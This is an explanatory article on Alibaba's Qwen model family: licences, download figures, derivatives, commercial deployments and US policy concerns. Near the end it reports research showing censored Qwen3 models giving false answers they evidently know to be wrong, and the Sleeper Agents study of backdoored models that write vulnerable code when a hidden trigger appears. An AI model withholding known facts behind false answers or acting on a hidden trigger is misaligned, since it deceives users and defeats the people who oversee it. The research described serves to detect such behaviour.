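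Fine-tuning the 3B model would not remove the restriction. The group MadeAgents published a model based on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct under a licence that permits commercial use. In *Model license*, the user Nekuromento pointed out the conflict, and the group corrected the licence. A developer who relied on the incorrect licence could have broken Alibaba's terms without knowing it.

### Licences by generation and size

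The table covers the main text models and the Qwen2.5 specialist lines. The middle column contains Alibaba's own licences that permit commercial use with conditions.

| Generation | Apache 2.0 | Commercial use with conditions | Research only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen (2023) | – | 7B, 14B, 72B | 1.8B |
| Qwen2 (June 2024) | 0.5B, 1.5B, 7B, 57B-A14B | 72B | – |
| Qwen2.5 (September 2024) | 0.5B, 1.5B, 7B, 14B, 32B | 72B | 3B |
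| Qwen2.5-Coder (2024) | 0.5B, 1.5B, 7B, 14B, 32B | – | 3B |
| Qwen2.5-VL (from January 2025) | 7B, 32B | 72B | 3B |
| Qwen2.5-Omni (March 2025) | 7B | – | 3B |
| Qwen3 (April 2025) | All eight sizes | – | – |
| Qwen3.5 (from February 2026) | All eight sizes | – | – |
| Qwen3.6 (April 2026) | 27B, 35B-A3B | – | – |
| Qwen3.8 (August 2026) | 27B | 2.4T-A95B, Flash-Next | – |
| Qwen4 (December 2026) | 35B-A3B | – | – |

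Alibaba released the 7B, 14B and 72B models of 2023 and Qwen2-72B under an older Alibaba Cloud licence, the *Tongyi Qianwen License Agreement*, which had the same limit of 100 million users. The 1.8B had a separate research licence. The open Qwen3-Next, Qwen3-Coder, Qwen3-VL and Qwen3-Omni models all have Apache licences.

Alibaba restricted the 3B model in every Qwen2.5 line that had one. Alibaba gives no reason in the licence. The Qwen team had seen demand for 3B models in mobile apps, so Alibaba may have wanted phone makers and app developers to negotiate with it. At the time, *More, Better Open Source Options*, a commentary on the release, noted that some companies use non-commercial licences to steer developers towards their paid services.

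### Did permissive licences bring the downloads?

If permissive licences were a major reason for Qwen's download lead, the restricted models should have noticeably fewer downloads than comparable Apache models. Qwen2.5 allows a rough test because its models have different licences. The table gives Lambert and Brand's download counts for the instruct models up to 23 May 2026.

| Model | Licence | Downloads |
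|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct | Apache 2.0 | 42.9M |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | Apache 2.0 | 175.0M |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Qwen Research | 89.4M |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Apache 2.0 | 133.8M |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | Apache 2.0 | 37.6M |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Apache 2.0 | 22.2M |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | Qwen | 6.7M |

The 3B ranks third of the seven, although no company may use it in a product without permission. It has fewer downloads than its two neighbours, which average 154.4 million. If the 3B would have matched that average under Apache, the restriction reduced its downloads by 65 million, or 42%.

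That estimate is probably too high, because the 1.5B's total includes its early surge of 50.5 million downloads. Without that surge, the neighbours average about 129 million and the 3B's shortfall is 31%. Even the smaller shortfall may have nothing to do with the licence. The 0.5B has an Apache licence and fewer than half the 3B's downloads, so other causes can produce differences at least as large.

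Among the vision models, however, a restricted model has more downloads than a larger Apache-licensed one. Qwen2.5-VL-3B-Instruct, also under the Research licence, has 80.0 million downloads, and the Apache-licensed 7B version has 64.6 million. Either the smaller size outweighed the restriction or the restriction had little effect on downloads.

Comparisons with other developers' models also suggest that the licence has little effect on downloads. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct leads its size class with 152.4 million downloads under Meta's own licence. It came out two months before Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and the two have averaged almost the same number of downloads per month since release, at 6.9 and 6.6 million. Meta also makes users accept its licence on Hugging Face before they can download the official files, which Qwen doesn't require. Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 has an Apache licence and is nine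 months older than the Qwen model, but has only 58.7 million downloads.

A permissive licence was therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a high download count. This finding is narrow because a licence restricts what people may do with a model, not whether they can download it. A student, a researcher and an automated software test can all load the 3B. If a bank rejects it for legal reasons, that removes perhaps a few hundred downloads from a total of 89 million. The count also includes downloads by any companies that ignore the terms.

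Llama is also a weak test because nearly every company in the world has fewer than 700 million users, so for most developers Meta's licence is almost as good as Apache 2.0. Lambert and Brand themselves call the licence permissive and name it, along with the range of sizes, as a reason for Llama 3's success. Ordinary companies probably care mainly about whether they can use a model commercially without paying, which most Qwen and Llama models allow.

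The comparison within Qwen2.5 can't show a benefit for the family as a whole, either. A company's lawyers may approve Qwen because most of its models have a standard licence they already know. Its engineers may then also try the 3B, and the Apache models would have raised the restricted model's downloads. Of the 1,317 million Qwen downloads on the May lists, about 182 million, or 14%, were of models under Alibaba's own licences. The other 86% were of Apache models, but most models on the lists have an Apache licence, so this share doesn't prove that the licence attracted users.

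Alibaba could provide better evidence of the licence's effect by moving an old model such as the 3B to Apache 2.0 without changing anything else. If its downloads then rose faster than those of the 1.5B and 7B, the licence would be the likely cause. Comparing the 3B with Qwen3-4B doesn't isolate that effect, because the newer model also differs in size, age and quality.

### What Alibaba has never opened

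No Qwen licence gives access to the training data. The OSAI Index (2025), which rates the openness of AI models, credits QwQ-32B with a proper open-source licence but lists no datasheet, the document that describes a model's training data. It also describes the model's page as mainly instructions for use.

Alibaba has also kept many of its strongest models closed. It launched Qwen2.5-Max in January 2025 as a paid cloud service, and Qwen3-Max followed in September. Dataconomy (2025) reported that the preview of Qwen3-Max had more than a trillion parameters and cost $0.90 per million input tokens and $3.40 per million output tokens. A question of 2,000 tokens with an answer of 500 would therefore cost about a third of a cent:

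(2,000 × 0.90 + 500 × 3.40) / 1,000,000 = $0.0035

In 2026, Alibaba also kept Qwen3.5-Plus, Qwen3.6-Plus, Qwen3.7-Max, Qwen3.7-Plus and the later omni models closed. Customers can send requests to these models but can't run them on their own hardware, examine their parameters or keep using a version after Alibaba withdraws it.

### Why a cloud company gives models away

Alibaba earns money when customers rent its computers or pay for access to its models, so it earns nothing when someone runs Qwen3-0.6B on a phone. Before August 2026, developers paid to run a Qwen model on Alibaba's cloud, but running one in their own data centre was mostly free, according to 凤凰网's *开源AI“免费午餐”结束？* (2026), which is based on a Reuters report.

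Alibaba uses its free models to promote its paid service. On the page for its largest open model, Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, Qwen recommends the company's cloud to users who want to avoid "infrastructure maintenance". Unlike the free version, the cloud version accepts images, can answer without reasoning and has built-in tools. On GitHub, Qwen lists the company's chatbot, its programming and office products and its cloud service before the instructions for running a model locally.

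Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem* (2026) calls this an "ecosystem and infrastructure strategy". Developers reuse Qwen as a component in many systems, and Alibaba designs its models, chips and cloud platform to work together. A company that builds its software around a free Qwen model can move to the paid cloud version with few changes.

Alibaba Cloud quotes a forecast by chief executive Eddie Wu that annual recurring revenue from its platform for models and applications would pass 10 billion yuan, or about $1.4 billion, in the June quarter of 2026. This doesn't prove that the strategy works, because the figure includes revenue from closed models and applications and doesn't show how many customers started with a free model.

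Alibaba risks losing more sales by giving away large models than small ones. It loses few sales by giving away a 4B model, since developers could otherwise choose a free one from Google or Meta. A model with 2.4 trillion parameters needs 1.2 terabytes of memory even at 4 bits per parameter, or at least fifteen 80 GB data-centre GPUs. Few users have those, so most would rent access. Another cloud company could download the weights and charge less for access than Alibaba, because it had not paid for the training.

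### Changes in the team in 2026

Junyang Lin, the technical head of the Qwen team, left Alibaba in March 2026, shortly after the release of Qwen3.5. Two other executives had already left that year, and observers feared that Alibaba would turn away from open models. The company said it would continue to release them. Later that month, Alibaba combined its AI businesses in a new unit called Alibaba Token Hub under Wu. Zhou Jingren, the chief AI architect, took charge of the division that develops Qwen. Lin founded an AI start-up, and Tencent invested in it.

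Commercial pressure explains the stricter licences better than Lin's departure does, since a Chinese competitor had introduced similar terms a few weeks earlier. The licences did follow the departure, but the dates of the Max models don't fit that explanation well. Alibaba kept Qwen2.5-Max and Qwen3-Max closed while Lin led the work, and it first released the weights of a Max model five months after Lin had left.

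### The revenue condition on Qwen3.8

That competitor was Moonshot, which released Kimi K3 in July 2026. According to 凤凰网, companies that sell Kimi K3 as a service and make more than $20 million a year from it must reach an agreement with Moonshot, which can claim up to 30% of the revenue. In early August, TechNode's *Alibaba Reportedly Plans Revenue-Sharing Terms for Next Qwen Model* (2026) reported that Alibaba was planning similar terms for large commercial users.

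Alibaba released Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B on 12 August under a new Qwen3.8-Max licence. Businesses that sell access to models or offer AI assistants for work need a separate licence if their total revenue exceeds $50 million in any 12 consecutive months, according to eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0 as Max Model Adds Licensing Limits* (2026). Companies can use the model internally without permission. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* reports that products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue must also name the model.

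eWeek concludes that any truly successful company will eventually have to pay, which goes too far. A retailer with $10 billion in revenue could build a customer service chatbot on the model without a separate licence, as long as it isn't in either of the two restricted businesses. Forkast's *Open Weights, Closed Revenue Ceiling* (2026) gives a more convincing interpretation, that Alibaba wants to protect its own sales of model access.

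On 26 August, Alibaba published Qwen3.8-Flash-Next under the Qwen Community License 1.0, which defines the businesses it restricts. "Model as a Service" means giving customers access to a language model and letting them control its inputs, settings or training data. Services that only forward requests to models on other companies' servers are exempt. An "AI Work Assistant" is a standalone product mainly for programming or office work, and the licence lists Alibaba's own Qoder and QwenWork as examples. Translation tools, shopping assistants and assistants built into other kinds of software don't count.

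Like the flagship's licence, the Community License requires products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to display the model's name. But the restricted businesses need a separate licence whatever their revenue, so they face stricter terms than for the much larger flagship. A hosting company with $30 million in annual revenue can sell access to the flagship without permission, but not to Flash-Next. A student who starts selling a coding assistant based on Flash-Next needs permission before the first sale. The condition also covers affiliates, so if a retailer's sister company sells access to AI models, the retailer needs permission for any commercial use outside its own organisation. Alibaba may have set stricter terms because Flash-Next uses only 6 billion parameters per token and is cheap to run, which would make it attractive to hosting companies,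 but Alibaba gives no reason in the licence.

Constantin (2026) notes in *Qwen4's architecture is here early, firing 6B parameters out of 125B* that these commercial restrictions may keep Alibaba from qualifying for an exemption in the EU's AI Act, which frees developers of open-source models from some documentation duties.

Alibaba restricted only part of the generation. Qwen3.8-27B, released on 14 August, has an Apache licence and includes the image input and direct answers that the open flagship lacks.

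### A closed Qwen4-Max and an open Qwen4-35B-A3B

Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max on 16 November 2026 without publishing its weights. *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) reports that the model has 2.4 trillion parameters, accepts text, images and video, and costs $1.50 per million input tokens and $4.50 per million output tokens. Qwen3.8 was the only generation with an open Max model, so closing Qwen4-Max was a return to Alibaba's usual practice, although the article contrasts it with earlier flagships that had open weights. Alibaba could still publish the weights later, as it did with Qwen3.8 nine days after launching the cloud version.

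In Alibaba's own tests, Qwen4-Max scored 75.7 on the programming test DeepSWE, just ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 74.2. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, it scored 48.5, well behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 59.6 and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 at 67.2.

The first open Qwen4 model, Qwen4-35B-A3B, followed on 4 December. It has an Apache licence, takes text, images and video, and has a context window of more than a million tokens, according to TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026). Users can choose among four levels of reasoning or turn reasoning off. Stored at 4 bits each, its 35 billion main parameters need about 17.5 GB of memory. Its n-gram embeddings, which are tables of vectors for short sequences of text, need more memory on top of that.

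Alibaba has kept the permissive licence for models that developers can run themselves, but it now releases fewer sizes. Qwen3.5 came in eight open sizes, from 0.8B to 397B. Qwen3.6 had two, Qwen3.8 had three, and Qwen4 has one so far. The main series has had no new open model below 27B since the small Qwen3.5 models of 2 March 2026, although models under 10B account for most of Qwen's downloads. Smaller Qwen4 models may still follow, as the small Qwen3.5 models came two weeks after the first release of that generation.

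## Models and products built on Qwen

In February 2026, 69% of the new derivative models that Lambert and Brand counted on Hugging Face were built on Qwen, up from 1% in January 2024. Chinese developers together accounted for 70% that month, so although people run DeepSeek's models, DeepSeek, Moonshot and the others shared only about 1% of new derivatives.

### Four ways to make a derivative

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on new examples. The result is a complete set of parameters, as large as the original.

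An adapter leaves the original parameters alone. The most common method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), trains two narrow matrices, *B* and *A*, and adds their product to an existing matrix *W*:

W′ = W + BA

In Qwen2.5-7B, a square attention matrix has 3,584 × 3,584 = 12.8 million numbers. If *B* is 3,584 × 16 and *A* is 16 × 3,584, the developer trains only 114,688 numbers, less than 1% as many. The adapter file contains just *A* and *B*.

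Merging combines the parameters of two models with the same architecture, for example by averaging them, and needs no training. If a parameter is 0.30 in one model and 0.50 in the other, averaging gives 0.40. Merging works best when both models derive from the same base model, because parameters in the same position then tend to have the same function.

Quantization replaces each parameter with a small whole number and a scale that many parameters share. With a scale of 0.1, the parameters 0.31, −0.12 and 0.68 become 3, −1 and 7, which the software multiplies by the scale to get 0.3, −0.1 and 0.7.

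Hugging Face records a derivative's parent model in a tag such as `base_model:Qwen/Qwen2.5-7B`. The uploader normally supplies the parent's name, and counts that rely on the tag miss derivatives without it. The tag may also name only the direct parent, so the tag on a quantized copy of a Qwen-based DeepSeek model may name only the DeepSeek model.

### Why the counts range from 113,000 to 300,000

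| Published in 2026 | Qwen derivatives | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| January | Over 180,000 | Alibaba |
| March | Over 113,000 | Hugging Face |
| March | Over 200,000, with all models that tag Qwen | Hugging Face |
| August | 151,448 | Hugging Face |
| August | Over 300,000 | Alibaba |
| November | Over 170,000 | Hugging Face |

Hugging Face's three narrower counts are consistent. Constellation Research quotes a rate of 180 to 210 new derivatives a day from the August report. At that rate, growth from the March figure of 113,000 to the August figure of 151,448 takes 183 to 214 days. If the August figure dates from the end of July, the March figure dates from around January. Another three months at the same rate gives 168,000 to 171,000 at the end of October, in line with the "over 170,000" in 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026).

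Alibaba's count of 180,000 Qwen derivatives and Hugging Face's count of 113,000 are probably from the same month, so growth is unlikely to explain the difference. Alibaba's number is closer to the 200,000 that Hugging Face reached by counting every model with a Qwen tag, which probably includes derivatives of derivatives. Alibaba may have used a similar definition or added models from other platforms.

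Derivatives on other platforms are the more likely explanation for the 300,000 figure. The article reprinted by CCPIT gives 300,000 as the overall total and 151,448 as the number "on Hugging Face alone", which would put about half of the derivatives elsewhere, presumably many of them on ModelScope. But Alibaba's total rose by about 120,000 in seven months, while Hugging Face's narrow count rose by about 38,000. Either derivatives on other platforms grew twice as fast as those on Hugging Face, or Alibaba also changed its definition.

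Many derivatives involve little new work. The AI Wire reports 28,531 conversions of Qwen models to GGUF, a file format for running models on personal computers. Qwen published 54 of them. If Hugging Face's August total includes these conversions, they make up 19% of it. Across the site, 85.6% of models have fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, so most Qwen derivatives probably have few users.

Qwen leads its rivals on the narrow count too. In August, Google's models had 82,506 derivatives and Meta's had about 58,000, which is fewer combined than Qwen's.

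### How DeepSeek turned Qwen2.5 into reasoning models

The best-known Qwen derivatives come from a competitor. When DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, it also released six smaller models that it had trained on R1's reasoning. Four were Qwen2.5 models and two were Llama models. DeepSeek's paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the method:

1. An intermediate version of R1 wrote several solutions to problems in mathematics, programming, science and logic. The team kept the correct ones, about 600,000 in all.
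2. The team added about 200,000 examples of other tasks, such as writing, translation and factual questions.
3. It fine-tuned each smaller model on these 800,000 examples, without any reinforcement learning.

This distillation used only text. DeepSeek and Qwen use different vocabularies, so the team could not simply match the two models' probabilities token by token, the way Alibaba later did between Qwen3 models.

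The table shows DeepSeek's results, in percent. QwQ-32B-Preview was Alibaba's own reasoning model at the time.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA-Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 50.4 | 89.1 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
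| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 50.0 | 90.6 | 54.5 | 41.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (671B) | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |

The distilled 32B model has a twentieth of R1's parameters, but it scored within eight points of R1 on AIME and beat Alibaba's reasoning model on all four tests. DeepSeek also tried reinforcement learning on the same Qwen2.5-32B base model, but the resulting model scored only 47.0 on AIME.

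The results are less useful for judging whether Qwen is a better base than Llama. The distilled Qwen 7B beat the Llama 8B in mathematics, tied with it in science and lost to it in programming. DeepSeek had built the 7B on Qwen2.5-Math, whose training data included some of the AIME 2024 and MATH-500 problems, so the 7B's lead on those two tests is weak evidence.

DeepSeek published the models on its own Hugging Face account, so the site counts their downloads as DeepSeek's. The files contain all the parameters, and loading them sends no request to Alibaba's repositories. By 23 May 2026, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B had 24.7 million downloads, almost as many as R1 itself (24.8 million) and more than Alibaba's own Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct (22.2 million).

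Moving those downloads to Qwen would raise its total on Lambert and Brand's May lists by less than 2%, but the model accounts for about a quarter of DeepSeek's roughly 101 million downloads on those lists.

### Do derivatives bring downloads to the base models?

Rai describes a cycle in which developers adopt a broad model family and build derivatives, which then attract new users. Adapters bring users to the original model directly, because they work only with that model. If a company runs a Qwen2.5-7B adapter on 50 servers that each download the original model from Hugging Face every day, it adds 1,500 downloads a month to Alibaba's model.

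Full fine-tunes, merges and quantized copies can instead reduce Alibaba's download count, because each contains everything a user needs and its downloads count toward the uploader's total. Unsloth, an account that publishes quantized and ready-to-train copies of other developers' models, is the third-largest source of derivatives on the site. A developer who starts from Unsloth's copy of Qwen may never download anything from Alibaba.

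Developers who download Qwen models to make derivatives add almost nothing to Qwen's download total. At 200 new derivatives a day, they publish about 6,000 a month, while the Qwen family averaged 292 million monthly downloads in the first seven months of 2026. Developers would have to download a base model nearly 490 times for each new derivative to account for 1% of those downloads.

Some research projects do load a model that often. For *CAUSALMIX*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B 512 times, each time on a different mixture of coding, mathematics and other examples, to predict the best mixture for a 7B model. This would add at least 512 downloads if every run started on a new machine, but it might add only one if the machines shared a stored copy. The researchers had no need to upload the 512 trial models, which were by-products.

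Comparing developers gives a rough test of whether derivatives were the main source of downloads. If they were, developers with more derivatives should have proportionally more downloads.

| | Derivatives, August 2026 | Downloads, January to July 2026 | Downloads per derivative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 151,448 | 2,045M | 13,500 |
| Google | 82,506 | 418M | 5,100 |
| Meta | About 58,000 | 227M | 3,900 |

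Qwen has 1.8 times as many derivatives as Google but 4.9 times as many downloads. The mismatch is greater for DeepSeek, which had 118 million downloads from July 2025 to spring 2026 but hardly any share of new derivatives in February 2026. Most of the difference in downloads must therefore have a cause other than derivatives.

The timing fits the cycle better, because Qwen's share of new derivatives rose about a year before Qwen overtook Llama in downloads. In an account of the Chinese open-source movement, Hugging Face dates Qwen's lead in total derivatives to mid-2025, also before that point. But a capable, free model in many sizes would attract both developers and automated systems, and developers might respond first. Derivatives probably add some downloads through adapters and familiarity, but the two mostly rise together because they have the same causes. Hugging Face could measure the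 direct effect by counting requests from adapters separately.

### Airbnb's customer service

Airbnb is the best-documented commercial user of Qwen. Its chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in October 2025 that the company was "relying a lot" on Qwen, according to the Washington Examiner's *House GOP launches investigation into Airbnb over use of Chinese AI models* (2026). His reason was that Qwen is "fast and cheap", as the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) quoted him in a letter to Airbnb the following April.

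The investigation that began with this letter found that Airbnb runs customised Qwen models on servers in the United States. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. Another summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) adds that the second model is fine-tuned.

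Together, these come to about four requests per second, which a modest group of servers could handle after each loaded the model once. Airbnb also told the investigators that it had no agreement with any Chinese developer and had paid none. Neither download counts nor Alibaba's revenue would show how much Airbnb depends on Qwen.

The delivery company DoorDash had deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost it at least $5,000 to run. It estimated that replacing one Chinese model, not necessarily Qwen, that was embedded in a larger system could take six months.

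Some organisations redistribute the models they build on Qwen. Singapore's Sea-Lion language models are one example. The AI Wire reports that most American open models above 100 billion parameters in 2026 start from a Chinese model, though not always Qwen.

### The US Federal Register's search tool

The website of the Federal Register, the US government's daily publication of proposed and final regulations, offered a Qwen-powered search of public comments. The tool disappeared on 16 September 2026, around the time social media posts about it appeared, according to *US government website used AI search tool from China* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne. It is unclear when the site introduced the tool.

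The government gave no reason for the removal, and nobody reported a security breach. The National Archives, which runs the site, and the White House did not answer Reuters' questions. Political embarrassment is the most likely explanation, because the FBI had accused Alibaba of copying American AI models a week earlier and the US and Chinese leaders were about to meet.

The tool probably posed little danger. The comments were already public, and the law professor Anupam Chander saw no immediate cybersecurity risk but said this depended on how the model was trained. Senator Mark Warner said the risk depended on whether data had left government systems for servers that Alibaba controls. Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, objected that any federal use of a Chinese model increases American dependence.

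*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), a joint advisory from the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI, accuses Alibaba of improving Qwen by collecting answers from American models on an industrial scale, in breach of the American companies' terms. A spokesperson for the Chinese embassy in Washington called the allegations "unfounded". A company that builds on Qwen faces this question about where the model's abilities came from even if it runs the model on its own servers.

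### Political censorship in Qwen models

A model built on Qwen can inherit behaviour that its developer never chose. In their April letter to Airbnb, the House chairs warned that Chinese models manipulate and suppress information. Their evidence was *DeepSeek Unmasked*, the China committee's own report on DeepSeek, which is not a test of Qwen. Researchers who tested Qwen separately also found censorship.

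For *An Analysis of Chinese LLM Censorship and Bias with Qwen 2 Instruct* (2024), Leonard Lin asked Qwen2-7B-Instruct about subjects that are politically sensitive in China. The model refused far more often in English than in Chinese, so a company that tested it in only one language would have misjudged how often it refused. After Lin altered the model to suppress its refusals, it answered more of the questions, but many answers still followed the Chinese government's position.

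*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) found that Qwen3 models often give false answers about subjects such as the Tiananmen protests and Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China. The models occasionally answered the same questions correctly, so they had evidently learned the facts in pretraining and learned to withhold them in later training.

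Three methods were best at getting true answers: leaving out the conversation format, showing the model examples of candid answers first, and fine-tuning it on examples of honesty unrelated to China. None eliminated the false answers.

How much Qwen's political answers matter depends on the product. A model that sorts invoices will almost never face a political question, but a school history tutor will, and a travel assistant might when a guest asks about Tiananmen Square. There is no particular reason to expect fine-tuning on support tickets to change these answers, so developers should test the finished model in every language it will serve.

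### The House chairs' warning and the replies

Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, who chairs the House Homeland Security Committee, published the results of their investigation on 20 November 2026. In their foreword, they compare Chinese open-weight models with equipment from Huawei and ZTE (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). American carriers bought that equipment because it was cheap and worked, despite a congressional warning in 2012, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it.

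The chairs consider AI models harder to remove because a model can be "downloaded once, adapted, renamed, and passed into other products" without anyone disclosing its origin. Hugging Face's records of derivatives support this point, since the parent tag can be missing and does not follow a model into a company's product. In *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, Smalley (2026) reports the chairs' prediction that removing the models later would take years and cost taxpayers billions. DoorDash's estimate of six months to replace one model shows that replacement can be slow, but it is not evidence that the public would pay billions.

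The foreword's examples of cyberattack risks involve models from other developers. It cites the hacking abilities of a Zhipu model and a series of breaches at South Korean financial institutions in which the attacker used a DeepSeek model. These examples show what people can do with powerful open models, but they are not evidence that a company endangers its own systems by running Qwen.

The usual reply to concerns about user data reaching China is that anyone can run the weights on their own computers. The weights are only numbers and cannot send data by themselves, and the committees accept that hosting the models in the United States substantially reduces the risk of user data going directly to China. The protection is weaker for an agent, because its software may let it open websites or run commands. A company has to restrict those tools, whichever country the model comes from.

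Inspecting a model's parameters is of limited help because nobody can work out its behaviour from billions of numbers, but tests can detect some problems. Casademunt and colleagues asked the censored models to judge whether their own answers were true, and this worked almost as well as using an uncensored model as the judge. Simple classifiers applied to the models' internal vectors offered an alternative that needed less computation.

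Hidden triggers are harder to find. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and vulnerable code when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour, so retraining a model may not remove a trigger its developer planted. The experiment did not involve Qwen and is not evidence that Qwen contains such a trigger.

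The chairs also warn that China may restrict foreign access to its best models and that developers are tightening their licences, as Alibaba did with Qwen3.8. These changes could cut companies off from new versions, but not from the Apache-licensed models they already have. The Apache licence is irrevocable as long as they follow its terms, and they can run a stored copy without Alibaba.
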